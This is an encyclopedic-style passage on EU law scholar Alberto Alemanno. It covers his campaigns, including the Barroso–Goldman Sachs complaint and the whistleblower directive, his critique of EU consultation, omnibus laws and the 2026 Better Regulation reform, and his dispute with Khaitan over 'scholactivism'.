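José Manuel Barroso was President of the European Commission from 2004 to 2014. In July 2016 he joined Goldman Sachs International, part of the American investment bank, as non-executive chairman. For 18 months after leaving office, former commissioners had to tell the Commission about new jobs and could not lobby it on their old responsibilities. Barroso took the post a few weeks after that period ended. The Commission's ethics committee thought he had shown poor judgement but saw insufficient grounds to say he had broken the EU treaty. It relied on his written assurance that he would not lobby for the bank.

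In *Memorandum*, Paskalev, Alemanno and Pech told the Commission that the committee had confused two duties. The 18-month limit came from the Commission's code of conduct, but the treaty separately requires former commissioners to show integrity and discretion when they accept jobs, with no time limit. If the end of the 18 months settled the matter, the treaty duty would have almost no effect. They also criticised the committee for accepting Barroso's description of his job without asking for more information. They wanted the Commission to warn him formally, call on him to resign from the bank and, if he refused, start proceedings over his pension.

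Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, received three complaints, from a group of current and former EU staff, from two law professors and from ALTER-EU, a coalition for lobbying transparency. More than 150,000 people had signed the staff group's petition. While she was investigating, Barroso met a Commission vice-president alone in a Brussels hotel, and the Commission recorded this as a meeting with Goldman Sachs.

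In March 2018 the European Ombudsman (2018) found maladministration because the Commission had never taken a formal decision on the case. She agreed with the memorandum that the treaty duty has no expiry date and that the committee had too little information about the job. She did not find that Barroso had broken the treaty. She asked the Commission to send the case back to the committee and to consider barring him from lobbying for longer. Barroso called her draft recommendations "a thinly veiled ad personal political attack" in his submission to the inquiry, quoted in The Irish Times' *EU Ombudsman calls for review of Barroso's Goldman Sachs role*. The Commission rejected both requests, and in July the European Ombudsman (2018) confirmed her findings and closed the case.

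From February 2018 the code extended the 18-month period to two years for commissioners and three for presidents. But Jean-Claude Juncker, Barroso's successor, had already suggested those periods in November 2016, and the memorandum mentions his proposal. The memorandum welcomed tighter rules but said they were no substitute for action against Barroso. In the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman asks Commission to reassess Barroso appointment* (2018), O'Reilly said the new code would not prevent a similar case.

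A speaker biography from the International Journalism Festival lists the Barroso complaint among the actions Alemanno was involved in. He certainly had a part in the memorandum, but his part in the complaint is less certain because the Ombudsman did not name the two professors. One of the three complaints came from the United Kingdom, where Paskalev and Pech both worked, so those two may have signed it without him. Campaigners also saw the outcome as theirs, and Friends of the Earth Europe's *EU Ombudsman demands action on Barrosogate* said that the recommendations took up ALTER-EU's concerns.

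### The whistleblower directive

In the 2017 interview, Alemanno said his students had "drafted the first EU directive" to protect whistleblowers. They wrote a model text for Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, as only the Commission can formally propose such a law. Green members of the European Parliament published a draft directive for consultation in May 2016, which seems to have come out of the same effort. The Commission made its own proposal in April 2018, and the EU adopted the directive in October 2019.

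Ashoka goes further, saying that the draft "now serves as the EU's first legal directive" and crediting The Good Lobby instead of the clinic. The adopted directive doesn't mention the draft. Its preamble refers to the case law of the European Court of Human Rights and to a 2014 recommendation by the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that court belongs to. EU preambles rarely acknowledge outside drafts, so the students' text may still have influenced officials. The draft at least shows that Alemanno's clinic was working on the problem before the Commission acted.

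### The roaming initiative

The claim about roaming charges is weaker. Alemanno was involved in a European Citizens' Initiative for a single EU phone tariff, which would have ended the extra charges for using a mobile in another member state. Citizens can use this procedure to ask the Commission to propose a law. The European Citizens' Initiative Forum's *The initiatives that did not reach the 1 million signature threshold* explains that the Commission has to consider the request only if the organisers collect at least one million signatures and reach a minimum number in at least seven member states. The Commission registered the phone tariff initiative in December 2012, and it closed a year later without reaching a million signatures.

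The EU abolished most roaming charges for travellers in June 2017. It had been capping roaming prices since 2007, and the Commission proposed further cuts in September 2013, while the organisers were still collecting signatures for the initiative. The initiative probably added some publicity to a policy already under way, though the International Journalism Festival credits it with "putting an end to international roaming" and Ashoka calls the abolition one of the clinic's major successes.

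Alemanno also gave free legal advice to the organisers of an initiative against the weedkiller glyphosate, which passed one million signatures in 2017. The Commission refused to propose a ban but proposed more openness about the scientific studies behind food safety decisions, and the EU adopted that reform in 2019.

### The Senate candidacy

In March 2018 Alemanno stood for the Italian Senate with Più Europa, a pro-EU party led by Emma Bonino, a former European commissioner. He received 5,613 preference votes and did not win a seat.

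## Views on EU lawmaking and on scholars in public life

Alemanno has argued in academic journals that people do not have equal access to EU policymaking, and his campaigns are based on the same argument. He treats this as a legal problem as well as a political one, because Article 9 of the Treaty on European Union commits the EU to the equality of its citizens.

### Unequal consultations

The same treaty requires the Commission to consult widely on its proposals. It usually does this through an online questionnaire, open to anyone for at least 12 weeks. In *Levelling the EU participatory playing field*, Alemanno (2020) argued that political equality obliges the EU institutions to give people an equal chance to take part in practice, not just to let everyone answer. The Commission decides whom to consult, how and when, and the people affected have no matching right to take part. He proposed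 new rules for consultations and wider changes to help people use them.

He gave figures on participation two years later in *Towards a permanent citizens' participatory mechanism in the EU* (Alemanno, 2022), a study for the European Parliament's constitutional affairs committee. The Commission holds about 100 consultations a year. A 2018 consultation on changing the clocks drew 4.6 million responses, mostly from Germany, but this was very unusual. The EU's auditors found an average of 2,000 responses per consultation in 2017 and 2018, excluding the largest consultation each year. Over a third of the consultations in their sample drew fewer than 75 responses.

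Business groups dominate the responses, and few ordinary citizens reply. Many questionnaires are highly technical and available only in a few languages, usually English, French and German. Alemanno thinks officials want technical data and tend to discount replies that express values, which are the easiest kind for citizens without research staff to write.

Alemanno wants the Commission to explain after each consultation which comments it used and why it disregarded others. He is also sympathetic to participation rights that people could enforce in court. Opponents say such rights would slow lawmaking, draw judges into policy and give companies even more influence. He replies that consultation is already unequal without them. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection about companies, which can afford more litigation than most citizens' groups.

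Others have a higher opinion of the consultation system than Alemanno does. Thompson (2023), in *Is the EU's consultation process broken?*, reported his estimate that industry associations submit 75 to 80% of comments, but gave no source for it. A Commission spokesperson told her that officials value contributions for their relevance and give no extra weight to any group. Adriana Bunea, a political scientist who studies consultations, agreed with Alemanno that the Commission should use simpler language, but she thought citizens had "a fair chance" of influencing policy. The spokesperson's reply leaves much of Alemanno's complaint unanswered, because if relevance mostly means data, treating every submission alike still favours those who can pay for data.

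Thompson also described a case that supports Alemanno. In a campaign that began in 2020, 120,000 citizens commented on a planned law to make large companies answer for abuses in their supply chains. The Commission left the main points of their responses out of its summary report, and the European Ombudsman later said it should have included them.

Alemanno's main institutional proposal is a permanent Citizens' Chamber, whose members the EU would choose at random from people with experience of similar bodies. Each year the chamber would propose topics for one or more temporary citizens' panels, which would advise the EU institutions. Random selection would reduce the bias that comes from relying on volunteers. He believes the EU could set up the chamber without changing its treaties. The Commission began running panels of 150 randomly selected citizens before some major proposals, and held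 three in 2023. Alemanno welcomed these panels, although they are not the permanent body he proposed.

### Less national elections

Alemanno finds European elections unsatisfactory because citizens vote for national parties, usually on national issues, and can't easily see how their vote affects the choice of the next Commission. In *Europe’s Democracy Challenge*, Alemanno (2020) suggested a single EU-wide constituency. European parties would present the same manifesto and list of candidates everywhere, so voters in Portugal and Poland could choose between the same programmes.

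The European Parliament proposed a much smaller version, in which each voter would have had two votes, one for a national constituency and one for an EU-wide constituency with 28 seats. National governments disliked the idea, and it had made no progress by the 2024 elections. Alemanno (2024) described those elections as "27 parallel national elections" in *To Survive the EU Needs Its Own Political Space*. He thought the reform would have been a "game-changer" despite the small number of seats, because every national party would have had to tell voters which European party it belonged to. He also argued that mainstream leaders help nationalist parties by keeping the contest national. This is plausible, but he offered no evidence that a Europe-wide contest would have won those parties fewer votes. He hopes the 2029 election will be more transnational.

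He accepts that electoral reform wouldn't be enough, partly because member states differ so much in population and partly because the treaties limit what the Commission can do. So he also proposed a European Question Time, a monthly public meeting at which the Commission, Parliament and Council would discuss requests from citizens. A request would qualify if it won enough public support, the votes of a fifth of the Parliament's members, or a majority in an assembly of randomly selected citizens.

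The three institutions could agree to this informally. Yet in a February 2026 post, "The Castle Method", Alemanno criticised EU leaders for trying to redesign the institutions through an informal summit, without the safeguards of treaty reform. The two positions are compatible if informal changes are acceptable when they add public scrutiny and not when they avoid it, but he would need to defend that distinction.

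### The case against omnibus laws

Since 2025 Alemanno has directed most of his criticism at omnibus legislation, in which a single act amends several existing laws. The first package, Omnibus I, cut back companies' duties to report on their social and environmental effects and to look for and address abuses in their supply chains.

The Commission says it is simplifying the rules to make Europe more competitive. It did not carry out an impact assessment comparing the likely effects of different options for Omnibus I, saying that the matter was urgent and that it had already assessed the original laws.

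Alemanno set out his objections in a Verfassungsblog post that he wrote alone, *The Omnibus Road to Constitutional Drift* (2025). He accepts that omnibus laws are legal in themselves and that the EU has long used them to tidy up its rules. But the 2025 packages change policy, for example by exempting more companies, so he argues that the usual safeguards should apply.

He then objects that the Commission's two reasons for omitting an impact assessment would apply to almost any omnibus, since almost any could be called urgent for competitiveness and all of them amend existing laws. If these reasons are good enough, the Commission has in effect given itself a permanent exemption. He cites a 2019 judgment in which the Court of Justice said that omitting an impact assessment requires a "particular situation", which the institutions have to prove case by case. He argues that a deadline the Commission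 sets for itself doesn't qualify.

Alemanno then turns to proportionality, the test judges also apply to rules such as those on cigarette packs. A missing impact assessment does not automatically make a law invalid. But in the later Mobility Package judgment on road transport, the Court said lawmakers must have enough information to judge whether a measure is proportionate. Alemanno thinks they lacked it for Omnibus I. For example, the Commission wanted to exempt many companies from reporting, but did not compare this with simplifying the reporting standards and keeping the companies covered.

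His last objection is that the Commission held closed meetings, which it called "reality checks", with selected industry representatives and left out affected workers, communities and civil society groups. In a longer paper, *The Legality of Omnibus Legislation Under EU Law*, Alemanno concluded that the proposal violated proportionality and undermined the treaty rules on participation and evidence.

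The proportionality argument is the most important and the most open to dispute. Oliver Mader, commenting on the Verfassungsblog post, quoted a passage from the Mobility Package judgment that lets lawmakers skip an impact assessment if they are in a particular situation and have enough information from elsewhere. The Commission could say that its earlier assessments provided that information, but those assessments examined whether to introduce the duties and may contain little about the effects of removing them. Mader thought the Court might become stricter if omnibus laws became routine.

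Alemanno would limit omnibus laws rather than ban them. Under an existing agreement between the EU institutions, the Commission may bundle delegated acts, detailed rules it adopts under powers a law gives it, only if it has an objective justification and the subjects are really linked. He would apply at least the same limits to omnibus laws, an idea he credits to Merijn Chamon. In a 2026 submission to the Commission, *Codifying Better Regulation*, he added that technical changes and policy reversals should go into separate proposals.

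His complaint about procedure soon had official support. In November 2025 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, found maladministration in how the Commission prepared Omnibus I and two other urgent proposals, on farming and migrant smuggling. According to MLex's *EU commission mishandled urgent sustainability simplification rules, Ombudswoman says* (2025), the Commission had failed to justify the urgency of Omnibus I and gave its own departments less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment on it. The Commission has said that its Better Regulation rules are not legally binding, but the Ombudsman thinks institutions should follow the rules they set themselves.

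The finding doesn't settle the legal question, because maladministration is broader than illegality. The Commission replied in February 2026 and, by Alemanno's account, admitted transparency failures but refused to withdraw or revise the proposals. In June the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) closed the three cases with the outcome "No further inquiries justified".

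### The 2026 Better Regulation reform

The Commission changed the rules themselves on 28 April 2026. The next day, Alemanno argued in a second solo post, Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026), that the reform turned the shortcuts of 2025 into normal practice.

Only "major" new initiatives and substantial revisions now need a full impact assessment, while "targeted" changes to existing laws need a lighter one. The Commission decides each proposal's category, so it can lower the standard by describing a policy change as an improvement in efficiency. It had already described the 2025 omnibuses as simplification.

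The reform also creates two procedures for urgent proposals. In the more extreme one, a commissioner can waive the impact assessment, the consultation and independent review, as long as the Commission publishes an analysis within three months. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, has no say in whether a proposal is urgent. Alemanno considers this a fundamental gap. One of the grounds for urgency is the "political context", which he thinks allows the Commission to rely on pressure it created itself.

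The Commission may also shorten the 12-week questionnaire by up to six weeks if it has already issued a call for evidence, a shorter and less structured request for comments. The Commission says repeated consultations tire people out. Alemanno expects the change to help organisations with enough staff to respond quickly in any format, the inequality he described in 2020.

He is also worried about "deep cleaning", a review of existing law in 12 areas that he says closely match the targets of the omnibuses. His view on enforcement is more mixed. He has long thought that the Commission too rarely acts against governments that break EU law, and it now promises to act faster. But it also wants more rules that apply directly and identically in every country, and he thinks this could move power from the member states to the EU.

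The reform has a stronger defence than his account suggests. *Better regulation in the European Union needs a fresh start* (2026), from the economic think tank Bruegel, acknowledged that the EU faces persistent complaints about the volume, complexity and cost of its laws, even though its system for preparing them is highly rated. The Commission also says it wants more transparency and better engagement with stakeholders, according to *Speed Over Substance* (2026), a briefing from EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks. But Bruegel called for more consistent application of the rules and stronger oversight, and EPICENTER criticised the quality of EU law as well as its quantity. Some people who want lighter regulation therefore share part of Alemanno's concern about speed.

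Both posts are about lawmaking in general and do not discuss AI. The first came out before the Commission proposed an omnibus to amend the EU AI Act, so it is not about that proposal.

### The scholactivism dispute

Alemanno makes these arguments as a professor, a journal editor and the founder of a campaigning organisation. In 2022 he defended this kind of work against Tarunabh Khaitan, a constitutional scholar who had criticised "scholactivism" in the *International Journal of Constitutional Law*.

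Khaitan defined scholactivism narrowly, as scholarship with "a motivation to directly pursue specific material outcomes". Under this definition, a scholar who concludes in an article that a law is unconstitutional is engaged in scholactivism only if they wrote it to get a court to strike the law down, not if they are merely pleased when a court agrees. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed Khaitan's article for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend recent scholarship, summarised the risks Khaitan saw even for honest researchers: they have to work fast, they may miss side effects outside the immediate dispute, and they find it harder to admit a mistake once the position has become a moral cause.

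Alemanno replied in a letter to the journal and at greater length in *Why Academic Ivory Towerism Can’t Be The Answer* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He argued that there are many legitimate ways to be a scholar, and that academics have a responsibility to act on what they know because special interests influence policymakers more than evidence does. He also objected that Khaitan's category is too broad, since it covers both unpaid work for a consumer group and a paper for which a company pays a six-figure sum. Alemanno wanted universities to recognise advocacy as part of an academic's job and to adopt a code of ethics covering matters such as disclosure.

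Khaitan answered him a week later in Verfassungsblog's *Facing Up* (2022). He wrote that he had never asked scholars to stay out of politics and did not object to their promoting their findings once the research was done. He was asking them to examine their own motives, which outsiders can't see. He also rejected the idea that a good cause or a crisis made the danger smaller, arguing that scholars need to take more care to avoid mistakes when more is at stake.

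Alemanno's reply does not really answer this worry. He is right that Khaitan had no data showing that a desire for results makes research less accurate, and disclosure would help readers judge work done for a client. But disclosure does little to correct the work of a researcher who sincerely believes in a cause and therefore stops looking for evidence against it. His distinction between public and private interests has the same weakness, because a commitment to justice can make people as stubborn as a financial interest can.

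Other scholars offered better defences. In Verfassungsblog's *Integrity and Independence* (2022), Vicki Jackson agreed that researchers must stay independent and open to revising their views, but thought good scholarship could still aim at material change. Adrienne Stone, in Verfassungsblog's *A Defence of Scholactivism*, suggested that caring about the outcome can make a scholar more persistent and perceptive, which is at least a reason to think the motive might improve research as well as distort it.

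Alemanno has since developed his case in *European Public Scholarship*, a collection of essays on public scholarship, meaning academic work done with or for policymakers, courts, the media or civil society. His introduction to the book, *An Introduction to European Public Scholarship* (Alemanno, 2025), extends the appeal he made in his journal in 2017 for researchers to engage with society. In the essays, social scientists who regularly do such work describe how they choose their questions, what methods they use and how they measure success. Their accounts could supply the practical guidance missing from his 2022 reply. They are weaker evidence on whether engagement distorts research, since people who have made it part of their careers are likely to think well of it.

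Alemanno's November 2025 post on omnibus laws holds up fairly well, because he states the limits of his argument and cites judgments that readers can check, as Mader did. His April 2026 post on the subject is closer to what Khaitan feared. He called it preliminary, but he published it one day after a major reform, and it makes several of the same criticisms as a press release that The Good Lobby had issued the day before.

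Alemanno also makes stronger claims in his campaigning than his legal analysis supports. In The Good Lobby's *Academics warn of back-door move to institutionalise deregulation* (2026), which announced a submission by more than 50 law professors, he called the reform "a calculated attempt to institutionalise deregulation". His articles give good reasons to think the Commission avoided its own safeguards, but they do not show that it planned the reform to institutionalise deregulation.

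He is also guest editor of a special issue of the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* on omnibus legislation. The call for papers, *CfP* (2025), opens in almost the same words as the post he published about two weeks earlier. The issue's subtitle, "Between Efficiency and Constitutional Integrity", leaves room for authors who disagree with him, but they would be submitting to an editor who had already taken a public position on the question.
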